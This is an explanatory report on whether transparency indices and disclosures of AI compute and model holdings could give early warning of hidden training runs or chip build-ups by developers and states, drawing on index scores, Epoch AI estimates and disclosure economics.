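# Transparency indices for AI compute and model holdings as early-warning tools

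## What compute and model holdings are, and who ranks their disclosure

A transparency index is a public scorecard that rates how much an organisation or state discloses about itself, regardless of what it owns or how well it behaves. An index awards points on individual items called indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much energy it used to train a model. Researchers at Stanford and partner universities have published an index for AI developers since 2023, mainly to make companies more open. Could outsiders also use this kind of score to detect that a developer or state is building something dangerous before they would otherwise find out?

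A score that did this would give early warning, which is a signal that comes before a defined event, early enough for someone to act. It would also sometimes give a false alarm, which is a warning not followed by the event. How far to trust the signal depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole group, with or without a signal.

### Compute as a stock and as a quantity

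People usually use "compute" for both the hardware that trains and runs AI models and the amount of calculation done on it. The same hardware can do more or less calculation in a month, depending on how heavily it is used.

Owners hold several makes of chip, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common data-centre processor) with the same performance. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, puts Google's stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents. Google's own TPU chips account for almost 4 million of those, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI gives an interval because nobody outside Google has counted the chips, so it works from financial reports and analysts' estimates (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,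 Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

Two owners with the same total compute can differ a good deal in the largest training run they could carry out, because that also depends on how the compute is connected. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. They note that developers usually keep a cluster in one large data centre because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

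The amount of calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps. AI21 Labs, a developer of open models, disclosed in 2024 that its training run took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, or 600 billion trillion steps. A year later it disclosed no such figure, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

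The two measures connect through time:

FLOP in a run = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of the peak that the chips achieve

The number of chips used and the length of a training run set only an upper limit on the run's compute, as a South Korean model shows. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker of state-backed AI projects maintained by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that SK Telecom trained A.X K1 with government backing on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, later 1,536, for about 73 days. The model uses 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged some 200 to 300 trillion operations per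 second, well below the manufacturer's rating. To estimate the actual compute, an outsider needs either the share of peak speed the chips achieved or details of the model itself.

### Model holdings

Model holdings are all the trained models that a developer or state possesses, whether released or not. Similarly, a drug company's holdings would include the compounds still in its laboratories as well as the drugs it sells.

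*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners". The US government had requested the limit to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. The model was part of OpenAI's holdings during the preview, although a list of products on general sale would have omitted it. Outsiders could easily learn of it because OpenAI had announced the preview, but a model that a developer trains, uses internally and never mentions leaves them far less evidence to find.

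### Why outsiders can hope to count compute

Trained models are files, so anyone who has a copy can make another while the original owner keeps theirs. Data and algorithms can be copied in the same way, which is why Sastry and colleagues single out hardware as the ingredient of AI that a third party could realistically track. They argue that large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre with a large power supply. They add that chips come in units that people can measure and report, and that very few firms can make them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. An observer can thus look for chips at the factory, in trade records and at the site where they draw power.

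Researchers can still only roughly estimate some compute holdings, although Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a more than fivefold spread. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

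Sastry and colleagues themselves raise a second reservation. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less hardware, and some narrow models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Counting chips helps most with large general-purpose systems at the frontier and may hardly help with a small specialised model that has a military use.

### Openness is not size

A capacity ranking is a public ranking of how much compute, or how many models, a country or firm has. A transparency index ranks how much a country or firm discloses about those holdings. A party can own much and disclose little, or the reverse, but the two rankings are easy to confuse because both are tables of familiar names and publishers call both "indexes".

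Among companies, Google is the clearest example of a large compute holder that discloses little about its model. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American firms, including Google, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet Google earned no points for basic information about its model in the latest Stanford index. IBM, which is not one of the five, ranked first with 95 points out of 100.

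Disclosure varies as widely among state-backed projects. In the CNAS tracker, the entry for Adastra2, a French research machine, gives its 112 AMD processors, its measured speed and its power draw to a hundredth of a kilowatt. The entry for an Abu Dhabi government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion lists "more than 4,000" Nvidia chips but gives no figure for performance or power. The entry for a university initiative in Cape Town, with a grant of about $4.2 million, lists the type and number of chips as undisclosed. The gaps in the Cape Town entry are no reason for alarm, because silence from a small holder means very little. However, an openness score cannot distinguish this from silence about a large stock unless the person using it also has a rough idea of the stock's size.

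Capacity rankings do not reliably supply that idea, because they are themselves built from disclosures. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), which counts chips by operator as of 1 October 2026, describes its figures for national computing clusters as exact and those for large companies as best available estimates. For some of Nvidia's newest chips, the large cloud providers do not disclose how many they offer, and for others the index leaves out the parts bound for China. The figures are most precise for the most open owners. An owner who hides chips also ranks lower, which is a worse problem for early warning because concealment then looks like low capacity.

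### What a declaration has to satisfy

A declaration is a statement by a developer or state about its own compute or models. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should have been declared. Independent verification means that a party the declarer does not control checks both correctness and completeness.

A firm that declares one data centre with 10,000 chips, and has that many there, has made a correct declaration. The declaration is still incomplete if the firm also runs a second data centre that it never mentioned, and checking the first site won't reveal this. Completeness matters more than correctness for early warning, because a developer with something to hide would do better to leave it out than to lie about it.

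Today's indices mostly don't do this kind of checking. Wan and colleagues describe a five-step method in which they design indicators, choose companies, gather information, score it, and then talk with the companies about clarifying and improving their disclosures. None of these steps involves visiting a data centre. Companies earn points for what they disclose, and readers largely have to trust that the disclosures are true.

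### The scorecards that exist

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to covering AI compute and model holdings. Researchers from Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton created it to score companies that build foundation models, large general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The third edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), covers 13 companies. Seven wrote their own transparency reports, and the index team compiled the other six. In October 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame still treated this edition as current in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

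Nine of the 100 indicators concern compute, and all nine are about building one flagship model, which severely limits the index as a guide to what a company has. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model behind each score: o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 for Google. A company could earn every compute point for its flagship without disclosing nine-tenths of its chips or a dozen unreleased models. The closest indicator to one on unreleased models is whether the company publishes a roadmap of upcoming ones. The scores also become outdated. Months after OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on sale, its score was still based on o3.

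The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practice rather than their transparency. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A to F in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey. The experts chose their own weights, and the Summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June. Openness helps a company's grade, but a developer that fully described inadequate precautions could still fail. The two indices can also rank a company quite differently, as with Anthropic, which has the highest grade from the experts but is in the middle group of the Stanford index.

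There are many more rankings of countries, and most of them measure capacity or policy. The Portulans Institute, in *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), sorts them into indexes of AI development and adoption, indexes of governance and responsibility, and a few that cover both. Stanford's index, described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), is typical of the development group. It combines 42 indicators under eight headings for 36 countries, with weights set by a panel of experts, and uses only publicly available data.

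Hardware rankings disagree because they count different things. China leads in state-backed AI supercomputers with 85, while Europe and Central Asia have 44 and North America has 41, according to Stanford HAI figures drawn from Epoch AI. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country. CNAS cites a June 2025 Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. Private firms own most of the large clusters, so a region can rank high in state-backed machines but have a small share of total computing power. Stanford HAI cautions that its supercomputer count is a proxy for a country's high-end AI hardware and excludes much other computing capacity.

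### Which part is a proposal

There are published scores of how much companies disclose about one model each, expert grades of company safety, and estimates of chips by firm and by country. A transparency index that covers a developer's whole stock of chips and models has only been proposed, as has using any such index to warn of a dangerous build-up. Sastry and colleagues list four ways to make AI development more visible through compute: estimates from public information, compulsory reports from developers and cloud providers, an international chip registry, and workload monitoring that protects privacy. They do not include a public score for openness, though such a score could draw on the first three.

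The gap is wider for states. No published index appears to score governments on what they disclose about their compute or models. The closest is the Global Index on Responsible AI, for whose second edition the Global Center on AI Governance brought together more than 150 researchers. Of the 135 countries it covers, 58% have some framework on AI transparency, but only 18% require public disclosure of the algorithmic systems government uses, according to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. This was the weakest result on any indicator. The indicator measures whether a rule exists for software in public administration, so a country could satisfy it without publishing anything about its chips.

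Some governments may also have had little to publish. OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, which predates most of the rankings above, found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. The OECD treated this as an economic problem, because governments would plan badly without the data. It is also a problem for a transparency index, because an empty declaration from a state that has never counted its chips looks the same as one from a state that has counted them and is withholding the number.

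## Choosing the event to warn of and the items to score

OpenAI's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 49 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Someone using the index to watch for danger would have noticed the fall but could not have known what it indicated. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI had become less open about how it enforces its rules for users, and it no longer named its compute supplier, which in 2024 was Microsoft Azure. A change of supplier might be related to a build-up of compute, but rules for users are not. The index team had also replaced or reworked 91 of the 100 indicators between the two years, so part of the fall may come from those changes.

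An index can only warn of an event that its users have named beforehand. The warning must also reach someone who would act on it, in time for them to do so. Four plausible candidates are a very large undeclared training run, a hidden build-up of chips, a developer keeping a powerful model unreleased, and a developer or state ending its disclosures.

### Who would act, and how soon they need to know

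A training run is the easiest of the four to define, because it has a start, an end and a size in FLOP. A regulator or government testing body would act on the warning by asking what the model is for and arranging to test it before anyone uses it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest runs currently last 100 days, based on models such as GPT-4 and Grok-3. The warning therefore has to arrive within a few weeks of the start, because after three months there may be a finished model that somebody can copy or steal.

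A hidden build-up of chips takes longer, and so do the responses to it. Rival governments might tighten export controls, open negotiations or build more capacity themselves, all of which take many months. The gap between the two leading countries gives a rough idea of how late a warning can arrive and still be useful. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If Washington learned of a Chinese build-up seven months late, the delay would equal the average American lead.

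The people who most need to know about a powerful unreleased model are those who would have to defend against one like it, such as software companies with security holes to fix. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If defenders first hear of a model when it goes on sale, they have about four months to prepare before anyone can download something similar. If its developer had already used it internally for three months and had disclosed it when that use began, defenders would have had about seven months.

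The fourth event, a developer or state that stops disclosing, differs from the others because the index itself records it. The index can detect a lapse reliably, but only after it has happened, so it gives no early warning of one. A lapse is more useful as a possible signal of one of the other three events. A regulator, customer or journalist could act on it by asking the developer why it stopped disclosing, and would need to know which item had lapsed.

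A lapse in disclosure is a weak signal because lapses are common and often have an ordinary explanation. Seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower the second time, and the number submitting their own reports fell from 14 to seven. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact FLOP figures, combined with other details of a model, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. A developer hiding something dangerous could give the same reasons.

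### From the event to an item

An index can warn of an event only if a developer could declare something relevant before it happens, or at least before it is too late to act. For each event, the table lists such a declaration and a corresponding item that an index could score.

| Event | What a developer could declare | Item to score | Nearest item in the 2025 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large undeclared training run | Start date and expected FLOP | Does the developer announce each large run soon after it begins? | Compute of the final run, for a model already on the market |
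| Hidden build-up of chips | Chips owned, rented and on order | Does the developer publish its whole stock on a stated date? | Hardware used to train one model |
| Powerful model kept unreleased | Date training ended, and any internal use | Does the developer report finished models that it has not released? | Roadmap of upcoming models and products |
| Developer or state stops disclosing | A list of the items it has withdrawn | Does the developer explain each withdrawal? | None |

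The most useful figure also depends on the event being warned of. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had trained its flagship model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it disclosed 7.38 million chip-hours on the newer H100 but not the number of chips. This change matters little for detecting a large training run, since chip-hours are enough for a rough estimate of the FLOP. But the new figure is almost useless for detecting hidden chips, because it is consistent with a cluster of 16,000 chips running for 19 days or one of 100,000 running for three.

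### The nine compute indicators

Of the nine compute indicators in the 2025 index, six bear on a build-up and three serve other aims.

| Indicator | What it asks the company to disclose | Companies with the point, of 13 | Bears on a build-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute usage for final training run | FLOP used in the last, full-scale run | 2 | Yes |
| Compute usage including R&D | The same, plus experiments | 2 | Yes |
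| Compute hardware for final training run | Type and number of chips | 4 | Yes |
| Compute provider | Who runs the data centres | 9 | Yes |
| Development duration for final training run | How long the run took | 3 | Yes |
| Internal compute allocation | How the teams working on the model share compute | 3 | Yes |
| Energy usage for final training run | Electricity used | 2 | No |
| Carbon emissions for final training run | Carbon emitted | 3 | No |
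| Water usage for final training run | Clean water used | 2 | No |

The last three items are for people who want to know how AI affects the environment. An energy figure can roughly check a compute figure for the same run, but it doesn't cover the rest of the company's chips. A company that trains in someone else's data centre can also earn the point without giving a figure, by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. This is a reasonable concession in an index meant to encourage openness, but an early-warning index would need the figure.

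IBM and Writer (a maker of AI for businesses) earned all six points that bear on a build-up. DeepSeek earned four and AI21 Labs two. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI earned one each, for naming themselves as the compute provider. An outsider learns from this that the company trains its model in its own data centres, but not how many it has or how large they are. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none.

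These results are worst for the developers about whom a warning would matter most. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about training compute for the models estimated to have used the most. An outsider can therefore use the six indicators to learn a good deal about IBM, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for about $10 million, but almost nothing about the companies that could train something a thousand times larger.

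### Why the final run understates a developer's compute

The compute of the final training run looks like the most natural item to score, but most of the compute that goes into developing a model goes elsewhere. Before the final run, a developer tries out ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final run's share at three companies:

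| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models and converted them into dollars, using assumptions about chip utilization and hourly chip costs. Their estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and the share drops to 12.2% without the Hailuo models.

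On these figures, counting only the final runs understates R&D compute spending by a factor of four to ten. The factor would be somewhat smaller in FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run. It would be larger if the figures counted the final run of only one model, as the index does, instead of every model the company released in the period. It would also be larger if they included the chips that serve customers, which a developer could switch to training.

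There is probably no standard number by which outsiders could multiply a company's declared final run to estimate its total R&D compute. Of the two companies that disclosed their costs to Wan and colleagues, IBM spent about 20% of its model's cost on the final run and Writer spent about 80%. One reason to expect the share to vary is that a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the experiments, which leaves more of its R&D compute for the final run. MiniMax's high share fits this explanation but Z.ai's low share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it is right.

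For early warning, total compute is a much better item to score than compute for the final training run. The indicator that includes R&D captures more of that total, but it would still miss a separate project with its own cluster.

A breakdown of how a company allocates its chips internally could in principle reveal such a project, but the boundaries between categories are unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it cannot cleanly separate frontier AI from core business, such as recommending advertisements, at Google and Meta. A company could therefore move chips from one category to another without declaring anything false. The breakdown is worth scoring only if it adds up to a declared total, so that chips left out of one category must be counted in another.

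### What the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds catch

Laws already identify large models by the FLOP used to train them. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses 10^26. An index could use either threshold and award a point to developers that list every model above it.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, and developers typically achieve 20% to 60% of that. At those rates, a 100-day run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold needs between 20,000 and 59,000 H100s, and one at the 10^25 threshold needs a tenth as many. Google's estimated stock of 5 million H100-equivalents could do the larger run in about a day if all of it worked as one system. The biggest owners could cross a training threshold many times over with a small part of their chips, which is one reason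 it is a poor guide to a build-up of chips.

A second problem is that the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 for the later date. If every new model above the threshold triggered a warning, people would soon stop reading the warnings. Regulators could raise the threshold over time, but then a developer's score could change even if its disclosures stayed the same.

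The count also misses a good deal. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models, so it leaves out those that developers have never revealed, which matter most here. Models appear in the count some time after their training ends. A model and the later versions that its developer makes from it by further training count once, so DeepSeek-V3 and its better-known descendant DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. Even famous models can be left out, because the count needs an estimate of their compute. The data that Epoch AI published with its 2026 analysis of leading models has no compute figure for GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, the two models with the highest capability scores.

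Models below the line can be just as capable as models above it. The same data put DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, with a capability score of 149.7. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scores 150.0, and a speculative estimate puts its compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost seven times as much. Estimates suggest that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If they are right, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model next year with between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a list that starts at 10^26 would leave out the new model.

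A threshold is still useful for deciding which training runs a developer should announce individually, but it makes a bad headline number and can't replace a declaration of the total stock.

### How old the information is

The 2025 index took about a year to make. The team designed and reviewed the indicators from January to April, and companies chose their flagship models as of May. The companies and the team wrote the reports in May and June, the team scored them in July and August, and companies disputed or clarified their scores until September. The final scoring and writing took until December, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results on December 9.

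The scores were thus about seven months old when they were published. That is long enough to complete two of the largest training runs, one after the other. Epoch AI found that 17 models led its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. In the seven months between the choice of flagship models and publication, the lead passed to o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, none of which the transparency index covered.

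The seven-week median somewhat overstates the turnover. It counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and the lead sometimes passes between two models from the same company, as it did from o1-mini to o1. But the median would have to be several times longer before a yearly index could keep up with changes of leader.

A narrower index could be much faster to produce. Two members of the team independently scored each of 13 companies on 100 indicators, making 1,300 decisions. Eight compute items would need 104. If the items stayed the same from one edition to the next, the team could also skip the four months of design, and lapses would be easier to spot. Automation would probably help less. Wan and colleagues tried using an AI agent as a researcher, and it was good at collecting scattered facts about how companies' products are used. But on the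 resources that go into a model, including compute, it found at most one extra item per company and missed up to eight that people had found.

Quarterly declarations, whether mandatory or voluntary, would shorten the delay but not always by enough. If developers reported at the end of each quarter and the index came out a month later, a 100-day training run that began in the first three weeks of the quarter would be over by the time it appeared. A run that began on the last day would have about ten weeks left, enough time for a regulator to ask questions. A build-up of chips takes longer, so a quarterly figure would usually come soon enough.

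An event-driven declaration is one that a developer makes when something happens, for instance within two weeks of starting a run above 10^26 FLOP. This would leave a regulator with about 12 weeks. However, a developer that is hiding a run files nothing, just like one that hasn't started a run, so scorers can't mark either of them down. A quarterly declaration solves this if developers have to state that they started no such run. A developer hiding a run would then have to make a false statement or leave a visible blank, both of which are riskier than saying nothing. The two kinds therefore work best together, since event-driven notices arrive sooner and quarterly declarations help catch runs that the notices left out.

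A warning rarely needs exact numbers, so a developer could declare a run as "between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP" and its stock to the nearest 50,000 chips. Outsiders could still see when the stock had doubled. Companies will object that up-to-date figures help their competitors more than old ones do, but Google's complaint was about exact numbers, and competitors would learn fairly little from approximate ones.

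### A list for a developer and a list for a state

Both lists below give points only for disclosure, but the disclosed figures are worth keeping next to the score because a sudden jump in declared holdings may be a better warning than a missing item.

A developer would declare these items every quarter, except for the notices of large runs:

- its total stock of compute in H100-equivalents on a stated date, with owned and rented chips shown separately;
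- the chips it has on order and the data centres under construction for it;
- the largest number of its chips that can work together on one training run;
- each training run expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP, within two weeks of its start, and a statement at the end of the quarter that there were no others;
- all the compute it used in the quarter, divided among final runs, research, serving customers and other business;
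- every outside company that supplies it with compute;
- the number of finished models above the threshold that it has not released, with the date on which training ended;
- any item that it declared last time and has now withdrawn, with the reason.

A state would declare less often, perhaps twice a year, because it has to collect figures from many owners:

- the date of its last count of compute and what the count left out, so that a state that has never counted can say so;
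- the total compute on its territory in H100-equivalents, with government and private hardware shown separately;
- every AI data centre above a stated power supply, including those under construction, with its owner;
- the compute that the government rents or owns abroad;
- the number of training runs above 10^26 FLOP that the government carried out or paid for, including military ones;
- the number of models above the same line that government bodies hold and have not published;
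- any item withdrawn since the last declaration, with the reason.

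## Getting declarations from developers

Developers have no general duty to publish the items on the first list, so an index would have to ask for them. The Stanford team asked developers for similar information in 2024 and 2025, and the results are the best evidence of how developers would respond.

### How the Stanford team gathers information

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, researchers searched public documents from ten companies, scored what they found and gave the companies two weeks to object. Since then, they have invited companies to write their own reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a search can miss documents, that public statements often answer an indicator only indirectly, and that searching takes a lot of work.

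In late April 2025 the team contacted 23 companies. Those that agreed to take part received instructions, sample answers and four weeks to write a report, with up to two more weeks on request. The team also wrote reports for six companies that had not submitted their own but seemed too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It based these on company websites, research papers, model documentation and filings with regulators. The two people scoring each report agreed on 89.4% of their decisions. Every company then received its scored report, whether or not it had taken part, and had a week to send a first reply. Many then exchanged emails and held video calls with the team.

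Bommasani and colleagues assume that companies will be their own best advocates, so a company's report should contain everything that could earn it a point. This is a reasonable assumption about companies that want a high score, but not about a developer that would rather accept a low score than reveal a large training run. An early-warning index is meant to find developers of the second kind.

### Who takes part, and who refuses

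In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted wrote reports. In 2025, only seven of 23 did, and all seven had also written one in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Microsoft also reported in 2024, but it declined in 2025 and received no score. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten unscored companies. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

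One company said it does not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The second reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. The third is more believable, because companies told the index team in 2024 that a disclosure may need approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives. A list of eight items would be less work than one of 100, but a company might need those approvals every quarter.

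Developers also lose little by refusing, because a missing row attracts less attention than a row of zeros. Microsoft owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips and Nvidia designs most AI chips, yet neither appears in the 2025 table. An early-warning index should list every developer it invites and leave blanks for those that refuse. Customers could also press developers to make declarations. Some developers told the Stanford team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, and a government that buys AI services could make a declaration a condition of the contract.

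### How much of a low score is secrecy

Companies score much higher when they take part. The seven that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. During the reply period, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31 to 41. AI21 Labs gained 19 points at this stage and finished with 66. Most of the changes came from the replies, and a few came from the team applying its standards more evenly.

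Anyone who treats a low score as a warning needs to know whether the company is hiding something or just didn't fill in the form. Wan and colleagues offer a partial test based on six indicators that depend on things that are public by nature, such as a log of changes to the model, which a searcher should find without the company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others averaged 3.5, which suggests that the companies that take part are also more open in general.

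How much of the 29-point gap this explains depends on the method. Companies that took part scored about 18 percentage points higher on the six indicators, which would leave 11 points for the effect of the form. But they scored only 1.3 times as high as the others on those indicators, and multiplying the others' overall score of 25 by 1.3 gives 33, which would leave 21 points. Six indicators and 13 companies are too few to settle the question, but on either estimate filling in the form adds more than ten points.

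Part of that effect comes from facts that searchers overlook. The team tried an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4, on the same six companies that the human searchers covered. On average, it found more than they did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. Experts still had to check its findings, because some looked relevant but weren't. The final reports combined the agent's findings with the human searchers', so overlooked facts affect the 2025 scores less than the 2023 scores, which relied on human searchers alone. The agent added almost nothing on compute, probably because there was little more to find.

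The compute scores are the clearest evidence of secrecy. Companies that wrote their own reports earned an average of 3.4 of the nine compute points, against 1.0 for the rest, but the first average falls to 1.2 without IBM and Writer, which earned all nine. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all wrote reports but disclosed almost nothing about compute. DeepSeek, which wrote no report, earned four points from what it had already published. A low overall score may well reflect the lack of a report, but a low compute score from a large developer mostly reflects a decision not to disclose.

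The 2024 results also suggest that asking for reports works fairly well with smaller developers but hardly at all with the owners of the largest clusters. When the team began asking, the share of compute points that companies earned rose from 17% to 51%, and six companies gave new information about how much compute they had used. AI21 Labs and the BigCode project, an open research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, gained the most, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI gained nothing.

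Some of the answers also contain mistakes. In 2024 Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 910,000 chip-hours and 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days make 1.8 million chip-hours. The reported chip-hours are probably wrong, because they would mean that the chips ran at about 80% of their peak speed, well above the usual range, while the higher figure gives a normal 40%. Readers can check for such errors only when a developer discloses several related figures, as Writer did.

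### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have a theory of when a party will volunteer information. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that a seller gains nothing by withholding information about quality if buyers can check its claims, because buyers will assume the worst.

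The same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose five developers own 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 chips. A regulator knows these five totals but not which developer has which. The more chips it believes a developer has, the more often it inspects that developer, so all five want to appear to have few chips. Each can prove its total at no cost.

| Step | Chips of the developers still silent | Regulator's estimate for each silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
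|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 300,000 | Those with 100,000 and 200,000 |
| 2 | 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 | 400,000 | The one with 300,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 and 500,000 | 450,000 | The one with 400,000 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Nobody |

At first the regulator can only assume that each developer holds the average, 300,000. This makes the two smallest developers look bigger than they are, so they disclose. The average among the rest is then 400,000, which gives the developer with 300,000 a reason to disclose, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends when only the largest owner is silent, and the regulator can then infer that it is the largest. If developers behaved like this, an index would hardly need to collect anything from the largest owner, because its missing entry would serve as the warning.

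### What stops silence from being informative

Unravelling depends on claims that others can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studied messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. If the claims in the example were like this, the developer with 500,000 chips would claim to have 100,000, and so would all the others. The regulator would ignore these claims and go on assuming 300,000. Crawford and Sobel found that such messages can carry some information when the two sides want similar things, though usually only in broad ranges. Outsiders can't verify most of what companies now disclose about compute.

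Even verifiable claims may mislead if developers choose which ones to make. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of lifetime costs that favours one model. The chart may be accurate, but a careful buyer should wonder which other charts the salesman left in the office. Similarly, a developer that proves the size of one data centre may have others that it has not declared.

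Disclosure also burdens developers with legal fees and lost secrets. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when disclosure is costly, only parties with sufficiently good news disclose. Suppose this burden is as unwelcome to a developer as an extra 60,000 chips in the regulator's estimate. The three smallest owners still disclose. The developer with 400,000 chips stays silent, because disclosing would be as bad for it as an estimate of 460,000, while the regulator assumes 450,000 if it says nothing. The largest owner also stays silent, so the regulator can't tell the two apart. If the burden rises to the equivalent of 160,000 chips, only the smallest owner discloses.

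Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers a party that might have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers, two of each of five sizes, and only one in each pair has counted its chips. The five that haven't counted have to stay silent, and they own 300,000 chips on average. If two of the others, with 400,000 and 500,000 chips, also stay silent, the regulator can't tell them apart from those five. The seven own 2.4 million chips in total, so the regulator assumes each has about 343,000. This is less than either of the two actually has, so neither has any reason to disclose.

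An index can reduce this problem by making developers state whether they have no figure or have one they won't publish. A blank is less useful because it could mean either. Some companies already do something similar. In their 2025 reports, Amazon stated that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google did so for 30.

The example also assumes that every developer wants to look small, but real developers have several audiences. Investors may reward a large stock of chips, while a regulator may respond to it with more inspections and a rival government with export controls. Outsiders therefore have no single "worst" figure to assume, and a developer may publicise a future data centre without disclosing what it is running now.

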